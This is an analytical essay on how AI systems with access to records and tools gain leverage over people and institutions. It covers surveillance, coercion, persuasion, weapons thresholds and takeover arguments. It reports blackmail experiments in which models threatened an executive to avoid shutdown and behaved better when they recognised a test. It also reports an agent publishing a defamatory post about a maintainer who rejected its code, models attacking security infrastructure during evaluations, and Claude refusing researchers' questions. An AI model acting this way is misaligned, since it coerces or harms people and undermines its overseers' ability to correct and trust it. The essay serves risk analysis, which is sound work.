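In 2026 these purchases became part of a dispute over what the military may do with Claude. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports, citing Anthropic's court filing, that the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, and six months later insisted on access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

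The talks between the government and Anthropic collapsed. *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the government specifically wanted Anthropic to allow analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws and barred defence contractors from using its products in Pentagon work.

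In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. He argues that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI.

The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, argues that law and policy already forbid mass surveillance of Americans, so a contract doesn't need to. He also objects to a supplier deciding which lawful tasks its product can be used for. In a CNBC interview in November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two Anthropic says it kept. Michael Horowitz, a former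 Pentagon official, told Axios that the department has enough policy on AI and that the dispute has more to do with personalities and politics.

Much of the disagreement depends on what "surveillance" covers. Just Security argues that the Pentagon does not count purchased data as surveillance. If that is right, Michael's assurance does not address Amodei's objection, because a contract for all lawful uses would permit the analysis Amodei describes. Anthropic's position is not entirely clear either. Scott cites a New Yorker story suggesting that the company accepted the use of Claude on foreign intelligence intercepts that include Americans' messages.

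OpenAI also says its Pentagon contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Axios had reported earlier that year that OpenAI's deal did not explicitly prohibit the analysis of purchased data, so a ban on "mass domestic surveillance" may leave open whether such analysis is allowed.

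The Pentagon has a fair point that a company's terms of use are a poor way to decide what the state may know about its citizens. But without a law on purchased data, the alternative is for the Pentagon to decide alone. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told Axios that neither arrangement is good for a democracy.

Courts have split on the designations. In August a federal judge in California struck one down, partly because she found it violated Anthropic's right to free speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2-1. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* attributes the difference partly to the statutes. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person".

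Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Washington majority did not require hostile intent. The government had shown that Claude declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the judges found it reasonable to fear that the model might refuse to cooperate during a military operation. Both cases concern the Pentagon's power to exclude a supplier, so neither ruling settles whether agencies may use AI to analyse purchased data about Americans.

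On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

### Whether AI changes much

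Governments profiled people long before they had language models. During the Vietnam War, the US Army used about 1,500 agents to spy on civil rights, anti-war and women's groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. Intelligence agencies later used software such as Palantir's Gotham to piece together a person's routine from location, financial and other data. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but doesn't fundamentally change whom governments target.

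But the expense of identifying people used to protect them. Lermen and colleagues call this protection "practical obscurity". Someone could have identified the author of an anonymous post, but for most authors it was not worth the hours. At the $1 to $4 per attempt that Lermen and colleagues give, 100,000 attempts would cost between $100,000 and $400,000. The comparison with the Army is crude, because its agents also infiltrated meetings, and compiling a file takes much more work than identifying who wrote some forum posts. But even several times that sum would be small compared with the wages of 1,500 people.

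How much protection people have lost depends on the records and on the person. Older software could already join two databases that shared a name or phone number, so language models add less to the analysis of call logs than to the analysis of letters, posts and interview transcripts, which people previously had to read. The need for human analysts protected people whom a government did not consider worth a week of an analyst's time, but never a cardinal or an opposition leader, for whom it could always spare analysts. There is still little evidence that governments now use AI to reach many more of the people who were once protected. Most of the Chinese and Iranian operations that Anthropic found used fewer staff to target communities that those governments had long targeted.

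The objection is right about who has been targeted so far, but it does not show that the old limits still hold. Where analysis is cheap, legal limits have to replace the limit that expense once imposed. The Malian consultant removed one legal limit with a request to a coding assistant, and American agencies avoid another whenever they buy location data instead of demanding it.

Cheaper analysis also produces more mistakes, because it can be run on more people. At the error rate of the Hacker News test, 100,000 attempts would attach the wrong name to about 7,400 people. Just Security warns that an analyst may trust the system's output too readily, and may fear blame for ignoring a correct flag more than for acting on a false one. A person wrongly flagged could be visited by the police or put on a watchlist with almost no way to challenge it.

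## How access becomes leverage over people and institutions

Leverage is the ability to change what a person or institution does by altering the consequences they face for refusing, what they believe or what they depend on. A record about a person changes what that person does only when somebody uses it. An AI system with access to records and tools may have leverage itself or give it to whoever directs the system.

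The definition builds on the political scientist Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957). Dahl wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He measured this as the probability that B does it when A intervenes minus the probability that B does it when A does not. If a manager would approve a request 20% of the time without pressure and 70% of the time under pressure, the pressure has a power of 0.5. If she would have approved it anyway, the pressure has no power, even if it was unpleasant.

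Dahl also separated the base of power, the resources A can draw on, from the means by which A uses them, such as a threat or a promise. The office assistant has a base because it can open all 400 staff files, but it has leverage over the staff only if it also has a means, such as the mail tool, and if the people it writes to would respond.

### When a threat works

Coercion makes the consequences of refusal worse. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling described the "power to hurt" as bargaining power and distinguished it from brute force. A burglar who threatens the owner into opening a safe, instead of breaking it open by force, relies on harm that the owner can still avoid by complying.

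Both conditions appear in a simple calculation. Let L be the loss threatened, p the probability that the victim suffers it after refusing, q the probability that she suffers it after complying, and C the loss from complying itself. Her expected loss is pL if she refuses and C + qL if she complies. Complying leaves her better off only if C + qL < pL, or C < (p − q) × L.

Suppose someone threatens to reveal an employee's medical history, and she expects disclosure to cost her $200,000 in future earnings. She puts the chance of disclosure at 60% if she refuses and 10% if she pays. It is worth her paying up to (0.6 − 0.1) × $200,000, or $100,000.

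A kidnapper who releases a hostage gives up the means of doing harm, so the chance of harm after payment (q) can be close to zero. With copied information, q is higher because the extorter can keep another copy, the victim cannot verify a promise to delete it, and her payment shows that she may pay again. If the loss (L) and the chance of harm after refusal (p) stay the same, a higher q quickly weakens the threat.

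| Chance of disclosure after paying (q) | Highest payment worth making |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | $100,000 |
| 0.3 | $60,000 |
| 0.5 | $20,000 |
| 0.6 | $0 |

An extorter can lower q with a record of keeping promises, which an anonymous one making a first demand lacks. The victim can reduce L by telling people herself, and if the threat comes from the office assistant, an administrator may be able to reduce p by disabling its mail account. The calculation leaves out panic, shame and principle, any of which can lead people to pay more than it justifies or to refuse a demand it justifies meeting.

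In an organisation, the person threatened may not bear the full cost of complying. Suppose the employee with the medical history is an administrator who can grant access to company files. Approving a request takes her a minute, and her expected cost, mainly from the risk of losing her job, might be $10,000. Even if q is 0.5, the threat works on her, though the company could lose millions. Records about one well-placed employee can therefore give leverage over the whole institution.

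### Extortion with stolen records

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to break into organisations, steal their data and demand money. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data, whereas ordinary ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. Victims who paid would have had only the criminal's promise not to publish.

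The agent analysed stolen financial data to set ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. It also wrote ransom notes that cited each victim's finances, number of employees and industry regulations, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours.

These details closely match the terms of the threat condition. Financial records help an extorter estimate L and choose a demand below the victim's limit. A threat to notify regulators raises L, and a timetable for escalation makes p look high. Anthropic's simulated ransom note presents the demand as a fraction of the potential losses and tries to make q look low by promising verified deletion. But a victim who had read the simulated "profit plan" for the same kind of attack would put q much higher, because the plan also lists selling the data to other criminals and making separate demands of individual donors while the organisation is still negotiating.

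The case shows that one person with an AI agent can produce tailored demands against many organisations at once. Anthropic doesn't report how many victims paid, so it's unclear how well the demands worked. The criminal chose the goal and supplied the instructions, so the case doesn't show whether an AI system would make a threat without being asked. Anthropic had tested that a few months earlier.

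### The blackmail experiments

*When AI Goes Rogue* (Harvey, 2025) describes tests that Anthropic published in June 2025 as "Agentic Misalignment". The researchers gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive called Kyle planned to shut the AI system down at 5pm and that he was having an affair.

Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In one run, Claude Opus 4 wrote to Kyle that the board and several colleagues, whom it named, would receive details of his affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Some models wrote in their reasoning that the threat was unethical. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone reduced the rate, but not to zero. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic had already published the test for Claude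 Opus 4 and wanted the wider study to show that other companies' models behaved similarly.

The threat would be strong if Kyle were real. He would lose little by cancelling the shutdown and could lose a great deal if exposed, and the system can carry out the threat with a few emails. The threat's weakness is q, because the system would still have the messages after he complied and could use them again the next time he planned to replace it. He might do better to have someone disable its mail account before 5pm. Since no real person had to choose, the experiments measured how often models attempted coercion, not how much power the attempt would have given them in Dahl's sense.

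According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. Anthropic attributes earlier models' blackmail mainly to a gap in safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tool use.

Anthropic tried several remedies on experimental models, first training a model on examples in which an AI system faced a similar temptation and resisted it. Across three tests, including blackmail, this reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding an explanation of the ethical reasons to each example reduced it to 3%. Anthropic got the same improvement from a much smaller set of examples in which the AI system advised a user who faced a dilemma. Those examples had little in common with the tests, so the improvement is more likely to carry over to new situations.

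A model can learn to pass a particular test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to near zero after training on scenarios similar to the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar scenarios much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Anthropic also says its audits cannot yet rule out that a Claude model would take catastrophic action on its own. These results cover only Anthropic's models, so a company that builds its assistant on another developer's model cannot rely on them.

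### Whether contrived tests matter

Critics object that the blackmail scenarios were contrived. One reader, commenting on software developer Scott Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, complains that the researchers gave the models easy access to everything they needed to misbehave. Shambaugh recalls that Anthropic itself called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely.

The critics are right that the rates are weak evidence of how often blackmail would occur in ordinary use. That depends on how often an assistant encounters a suitable situation and how often it then resorts to blackmail. The experiments estimate only the second figure, and only for one situation. No one has measured the first, but if one task in ten million combined a secret, a threat of shutdown and a way to send mail, a model with a 96% rate would produce about one case of blackmail in ten million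 tasks.

However, one counterexample from an artificial test is still enough to disprove a general claim, such as a company's assumption that safety training would stop every mainstream model from threatening its own users. The tests also rely on common conditions, since office mailboxes contain personal secrets and companies often replace software.

An artificial test can also understate a problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. Harvey reports blackmail in 55.1% of cases where models treated the scenario as real and 6.5% where they treated it as a test. These figures show only a correlation, and they cannot be a breakdown of the five rates above, which are all higher than 55.1%. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites a more direct experiment, in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising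 a test and its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. At least some of that model's good behaviour in the scenario therefore depended on recognising the test.

Lynch and colleagues also searched for new failures in simulated workplaces. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote. The researchers warn that they deliberately looked for such cases and tailored many scenarios to particular models, so their findings can't be used to estimate how common the behaviour is. For the 400-person company, though, this danger is more plausible than an assistant that resists replacement, because it requires only an employee with a grudge and an assistant that will open the file.

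### An agent's attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, running on free software called OpenClaw, published an attack on Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib. Matplotlib is a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The project requires a human who understands any new code to be involved in submitting it. The agent had submitted a change, and Shambaugh had closed the request.

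The agent then looked through Shambaugh's past contributions, searched the web for personal information and published a blog post about him. The post accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy, attributed his decision to insecurity and presented invented details as fact. Shambaugh says the agent tried to bully its way into the software by attacking his reputation. The agent later apologised and went on submitting code to other projects.

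By Schelling's criteria, the post was a poor threat because the agent had already published it, so Shambaugh could no longer avoid the harm by accepting the code. Accepting it might still have spared him further posts, and other maintainers might have taken the attack as a warning. Shambaugh calls the attack ineffectual, though he believes a similar one would work today against the right person.

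The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later and denied ordering or reviewing the post. The operator had told the agent to blog frequently, and usually answered its questions about comments with replies like "you respond, dont ask me". The file that defined the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down, but also not to be an asshole. It contained no instruction to attack anyone.

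In a follow-up post, Shambaugh, who was the target of the attack, gives his own estimate of a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. He bases the 75% on 59 hours of continuous activity and on long posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. But the operator's account cannot be verified, and the only independent record is of the agent's public activity on GitHub.

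If Shambaugh is right, the case partly addresses the objection about contrived tests, because nobody designed the situation to provoke an attack. But a single incident cannot show how often agents react this way when people reject their work. The case also shows that such an attack requires little access. The agent used public information and a blog its operator had told it to run, so restricting its access to confidential records would not have prevented the attack.

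### Four routes that need no threat

Deception changes what people believe, so that they act without understanding what they are doing. The office assistant could write to an accounts clerk in the finance director's name and ask her to change a supplier's bank details. With access to past mail, it could imitate the director's phrasing and mention a real invoice. The clerk faces no threat and sees no reason to refuse. A phone call to the director would expose the trick, but it would do little for a clerk under threat, because she already knows what is happening.

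Criminals and governments already use AI systems for impersonation. Anthropic's 2025 threat report describes North Korean operatives who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies. Many seemed unable to do basic technical work or write professional messages without it. Their employers paid them because they had been misled about the operatives' skills and identities.

Persuasion also changes beliefs, but the person knows what action is being requested and decides in response to arguments or appeals. The assistant might persuade an administrator to connect it to the payroll system by telling her, perhaps truthfully, that this would save her a day's work each month. A company can forbid an assistant to impersonate people, but it can hardly forbid it to give reasons, which is part of its job. Persuasion becomes deception when the reasons are knowingly false, and an employee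 may not be able to tell the difference.

A system may also control a step that other people depend on. A supplier waiting for a $1,840 payment due Friday depends on the assistant to make it. If the assistant holds the invoice back and asks for more documents, the supplier will probably send them, even if the assistant makes no threat and tells no lie. If the assistant offers to release the payment only in return for something else, its control of the step becomes coercion. An agent that approves requests for staff files has similar leverage over the people requesting them. The company can limit this leverage by keeping another way to complete the step, but that becomes harder once the staff who used to pay invoices have moved to other jobs.

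Finally, a system can pay people to act. Unlike a threat, an offer leaves someone who refuses it no worse off. The assistant could use its payment tool to hire a freelancer to make phone calls, open an account or photograph a building. The freelancer has no secret to protect and might not realise that the customer is software. The assistant's $5,000 limit applies to each invoice but not to the total, so the assistant could buy $100,000 worth of other people's work with 20 invoices.

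### How well AI systems persuade

Persuasion has the strongest experimental evidence of these four routes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political, so the results measure a change relative to no persuasion, much as Dahl's definition requires.

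| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in participants' views, in points | Lead of the AI systems, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople recruited at random | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, received about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI systems and see what the systems would have written at any point in a past conversation. After coaching, they shifted views by 9.7 points, still 4.1 points less than the AI systems did.

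The AI systems' persuasive advantage over the coached debaters seems to come from the volume of information. The systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the systems to human length and speed, the systems were no more persuasive than the debaters, and checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

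This explanation doesn't depend on private knowledge about the listener. Denying a company's assistant access to staff files would make blackmail and impersonation harder, but the assistant could still send the company's administrators long, well-informed messages.

The fourth experiment tested whether persuasion affected what people did with money. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

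Most of these effects had faded by September 2026, when the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who answered questions about policy, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants from the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

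The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, with only £1 at stake. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people who would not volunteer for such a conversation may respond differently, and that the AI systems may have no advantage over someone the listener already trusts. An employee asked to release a large payment would have more reason to be cautious than the participants did.

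*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum essay, argues that a modest advantage in persuasion could be enough for an AI system to take political power. In its scenario, the system supports many ambitious people at once and concentrates on those who make progress. The essay cites dictators as proof that persuasion and organisation can win control of a country. It answers the objection that they were lucky by arguing that a system could wait for an opportunity or help create one. A commenter doubts that AI systems will soon surpass people at persuasion, because evolution has shaped human minds for it. The trial weakens the commenter's objection for short text conversations. But it gives little support to the idea that a system could keep followers loyal for years, which is harder, because most of the measured effect disappeared within months.

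Persuasion doesn't need to last when the goal is a single action. Participants who donated to the charity after the first conversation no longer had the money, whatever they decided about the second bonus. An administrator who approves a connector may soon regret it, but the assistant keeps the access until someone revokes it.

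## How this differs from weapons capability

Weapons capability is the ability to make, obtain or use something that physically injures people or destroys property. A language model has a form of this capability if it can supply the expertise someone would need to do so. The office assistant may have none, but it could still disclose 400 people's sick leave or pay a fraudulent supplier. The two dangers call for different safeguards, although several of the differences between the dangers are only of degree.

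### Six points of comparison

| | Weapons capability | Leverage through access |
|---|---|---|
| Where the danger sits | In the model and any stolen copy of it | In the deployment, with its tools, records and accounts |
| Material bottlenecks | Materials, equipment and practical skill | Few, because the accounts and records already exist |
| Dependence on compliance | Low once someone uses the weapon | High, because banks, staff or victims have to act |
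| Reversibility | Deaths are permanent | Companies can often reverse payments, but not disclosures |
| Ease of detection | Purchases and facilities leave physical traces | Misuse leaves logs but resembles ordinary work |
| What a test before release can show | Whether the model can do certain expert tasks | Little about the tools that customers connect later |

Anyone who steals a model that can help design a weapon also gains that ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, therefore covers theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. By contrast, a stolen copy of the office assistant's model could not open staff files without the employer's credentials. Deployment also affects the risk from weapons capability. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the filters that block dangerous requests, so the same model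 can do more harm when used by some customers than by others.

Someone with a correct weapon design still has to acquire materials and equipment and then do practical work that may fail. An AI assistant with tools faces fewer obstacles of this kind, since a tool call takes seconds. The difference shrinks once a system can spend money, because it can then buy materials and pay people to do the practical work.

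A bomb injures people whether or not they cooperate, but a payment fails if the bank declines it, and a threat fails if complying would be worse for the victim than refusing. This is the largest of the six differences, but software often complies on people's behalf. When the company connected its assistant to the bank, it agreed in advance to pay every invoice up to $5,000, so nobody decides on each one. Weapons also depend on compliance more than the bomb example suggests, because armies need soldiers who follow orders and a military threat works only if the other side gives way.

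Stix and colleagues rate loss-of-control scenarios by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). Their mildest category, "deviation", covers events that are relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can contain, though perhaps only with great effort, and "strict" loss of control means human extinction. A mistaken payment of $1,840 is a deviation, and the supplier might return it. Publishing 400 medical histories fits that category less well, because nobody could make readers forget what they had read.

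The two risks differ only slightly in how easy they are to detect. A log can record every file the assistant opened, which is more than investigators usually learn about work in a private laboratory. But the log may not show whether the task required the file, while an order for unusual materials can be suspicious in itself.

Before releasing a model, a developer can test it on expert tasks and compare the results with a threshold. This can reveal a dangerous ability, though it cannot prove that the model lacks one. Such testing is much less informative about the risks from access, because customers connect their own files and tools after release. The developer could test its own assistant, but the result might no longer hold once someone added a connector.

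Developers can at least test how a model behaves when it could overstep. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes simulated hacking exercises in which a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and its successor GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI notes that the models were tested without production safeguards. The tests also covered only one kind of situation. Even in that situation, if a model made no attempts in 100 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which matters for a model that runs millions of tasks.

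### Thresholds for weapons and hacking

Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons of these kinds and deploy them with potentially catastrophic results. The unofficial summary *CB Threat Models* reports that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold.

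CB-2 concerns new weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes.

In May 2026 Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". Previously, a model met the threshold if it could help such actors create or obtain the weapons and deploy them. Now it must be able to replace a scarce expert, which is harder, so a model that falls short of the new threshold might have met the old one.

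OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives one reason for concern about models still in development: OpenAI's agents had compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face, during a hacking evaluation.

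In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test Astra found and exploited two other flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led trials, it produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

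OpenAI's plain-language description of the threshold includes the condition "with the right tools and access". In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, the company has measured Astra's absolute capability, not what any particular deployment could do. But its response includes limits on deployment. Only a small group of testers can use Astra for advanced security work at first, and automated monitors can stop actions that appear unauthorised.

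Hacking falls between the two kinds of danger because a model can use its capability to gain access. A model as skilled as Astra may be able to break into accounts that nobody gave it access to. The Critical threshold covers such break-ins, but not access that a company grants.

### Whether any framework sets a threshold for access

Anthropic says language models were "essentially chat interfaces" when it wrote its first policy in September 2023. It says new risks have since come with web browsing, computer use and autonomous action. It describes all three as capabilities, though a browser is also an affordance, which a customer can add or remove.

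One entry in Anthropic's current table of thresholds comes close to a limit on access. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets" and a moderate ability to act autonomously and covertly. It applies if these systems could plausibly commit sabotage that irreversibly makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the problem to arise first inside AI companies, where a system could influence the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety, and it might later arise in governments. The recommended measures include dividing up and restricting the systems' access.

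But access is only one of several conditions, and Anthropic does not define "extensive". The office assistant has extensive access within its company but could hardly contribute to a global catastrophe. Neither Anthropic's table nor OpenAI's definition of Critical sets a level of access that would alone require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's table also has no separate threshold for hacking. Restrictions on particular uses, such as those at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, come from contracts and usage policies instead.

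A developer would find it hard to apply a threshold for access, because its customers decide what to connect to its models. However, a threshold need not describe a single model. Anthropic also has a threshold for automated research, which can be met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic declared this threshold met in a share prospectus filed on 10 November, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold.

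If Anthropic can assess its research as a whole, an organisation that deploys agents could assess their combined access. Someone outside the organisation would need to check that assessment. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the risk reports that Anthropic now publishes but cautions that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

### The argument that power needs no weapons

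In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how a system much more intelligent than people might gain resources through planning, persuasion, hacking and making money. Toby Ord, another philosopher, pointed out in *The Precipice* (2020) that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan gained power by using words to get millions of people to fight for them, not through physical strength. An AI system that could persuade or coerce people would therefore not need robots to gain power.

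Their reasoning supports an argument with three premises:

1. People exercise power on a large scale mainly through words, money and records.
2. Institutions act on instructions that arrive in digital form.
3. An AI system with access can issue such instructions.

The conclusion is that an AI system could gain great power without weapons.

Words and money often have force behind them. A tenant obeys an eviction order partly because officers will remove her if she doesn't, and a contract is worth more where courts enforce it. Ord's conquerors commanded armies, and Bostrom's scenario includes a final stage in which the system may attack people openly, using technology it developed in secret. So the first premise supports the narrower conclusion that a system need not hold weapons itself if people who hold them will follow its instructions. Even so, the system would have considerable room to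 act, because clerks and suppliers follow most instructions out of routine, without wondering who would enforce them.

Institutions act on digital instructions, but they check unusual ones. Suppose the office assistant tried to take $10 million in 2,000 payments of $5,000. If each payment independently had a 0.1% chance of being noticed, the probability that none would be noticed is 0.999^2000, or about 13.5%. If each had a 1% chance, that probability would fall to about two in a billion.

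The payments would not be independent. An auditor who accepts a false supplier may accept all of its invoices, but one who finds a false invoice will probably look for more. Bigger steps, such as selling the company or replacing its directors, need signatures and meetings that a payment tool cannot supply. These checks protect an institution only while people keep doing them, and companies often buy an assistant so they can spend less time on them.

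An AI system can issue instructions only where it has access. Access to one company's accounts gives it some power over that company. Great power would require access to many institutions, which a system might gain by hacking or because thousands of organisations had installed the same model. The copies would also need to work towards a common aim. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales accepts that AI systems could come to outnumber people and might cooperate, but notes that this depends partly on whether they can cooperate with one another more easily than with humans.

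The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that people will keep complying once they realise what is happening. At the 400-person company, an administrator can revoke the assistant's credentials in minutes. Bales argues that, on a larger scale, people would probably retaliate against a system that used force, with help from any other AI systems they controlled. Such a system might therefore do better to trade with people, as countries often do instead of going to war. The possibility of trade complicates the case that people would lose control, although trade can also give one side power over the other.

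Another difficulty, according to Bales, is that an AI system would have reason to control people only if its abilities fell within a middle range. People could stop a weaker system from controlling them, while a stronger one might have no use for their labour and nothing to fear from them. It is unclear whether any system would stay in that range for long. The strongest systems could still be dangerous, since they could take resources that people need.

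People can withdraw their compliance only if they notice the problem, can act together and have another way to get the work done. A clerk who refuses an instruction alone may lose her job. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe how people could gradually lose the ability to withdraw compliance as they transfer important decisions to AI systems, lose much of their influence, and then lose any realistic means of recovering it. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone does not cause this, because people may keep the right to decide and the option of replacing the system.

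Even if AI systems gain great power, people do not necessarily lose it. Bales distinguishes "power-to", the capacity to do things, from "power-over", power over other people in Dahl's sense. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may grow rich and so gain power-to, but the patients gain it too. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is that money and resources help with almost any goal. This argument concerns power-to. To conclude that people will lose power, one must also show that the systems would take resources people need, or use what they gain to control people.

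Whether they would do so depends partly on their goals. A system whose goal is to pay this week's invoices has little reason to influence a government, while one that tries to maximise profit without limit of time or amount has more. Bales considers it an open question whether systems will develop such unlimited goals, and concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI systems to gain extreme power, and that the case for this happening is speculative.

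The argument is strong for a single institution, because an agent with the right access could seriously harm a company or public agency before anyone stopped it, without needing a weapon. The argument is much weaker for a whole country, because it depends on many institutions either failing to notice what the agent is doing or continuing to comply after they notice. No known incident comes close to showing that this would happen.

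### Intrusion into a power grid

A cyberattack on a power grid can have effects similar to those of a conventional weapon. In December 2015, hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews restored it within hours, partly by operating equipment by hand. The attackers sent commands to the control equipment, which carried them out without any person having to comply.

The harm from a blackout could count as either reversible or irreversible. Engineers can reconnect a district in an afternoon, but replacing a large transformer can take more than a year, and the deaths of patients whose ventilators stop are permanent. A blackout is easy to detect, but investigators may need weeks to establish its cause.

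Asking how a system obtained control of the grid is more useful than asking whether the attack counts as a weapon. If an AI system broke in, it needed hacking ability, and a test for that ability before release could have given some warning. If the grid operator had connected it as an assistant, even a model that can't hack could cause a blackout by mistake. OpenAI's Critical threshold would help with the break-in but not with the mistake.

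### A laboratory that takes orders remotely

Some laboratories carry out experiments that customers specify online. A model with dangerous biological expertise could use such a laboratory for equipment and practical skill, which would remove part of the material bottleneck. The model would still need an account and money, and the laboratory would have to accept its order.

The danger comes from combining weapons expertise with a laboratory account, as in Spera's example of combining the ability to read records with the ability to send mail. A model with the expertise but no account can only advise people, while an ordinary model with an account can order only ordinary experiments. The developer can test the expertise and the laboratory can control the account, but neither may know that the model has both. Anthropic defines CB-2 by what a human team could do with a model, so the definition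 does not directly describe an agent that places its own orders.

The laboratory is therefore an important safeguard, because it can verify who its customers are, screen their orders and have a person review the doubtful ones. This works only if the reviewers can recognise a harmful order, which is harder when the order is for something new. Of the three cases, this one is closest to ordinary weapons capability, because removing the model's expertise would remove most of the danger.

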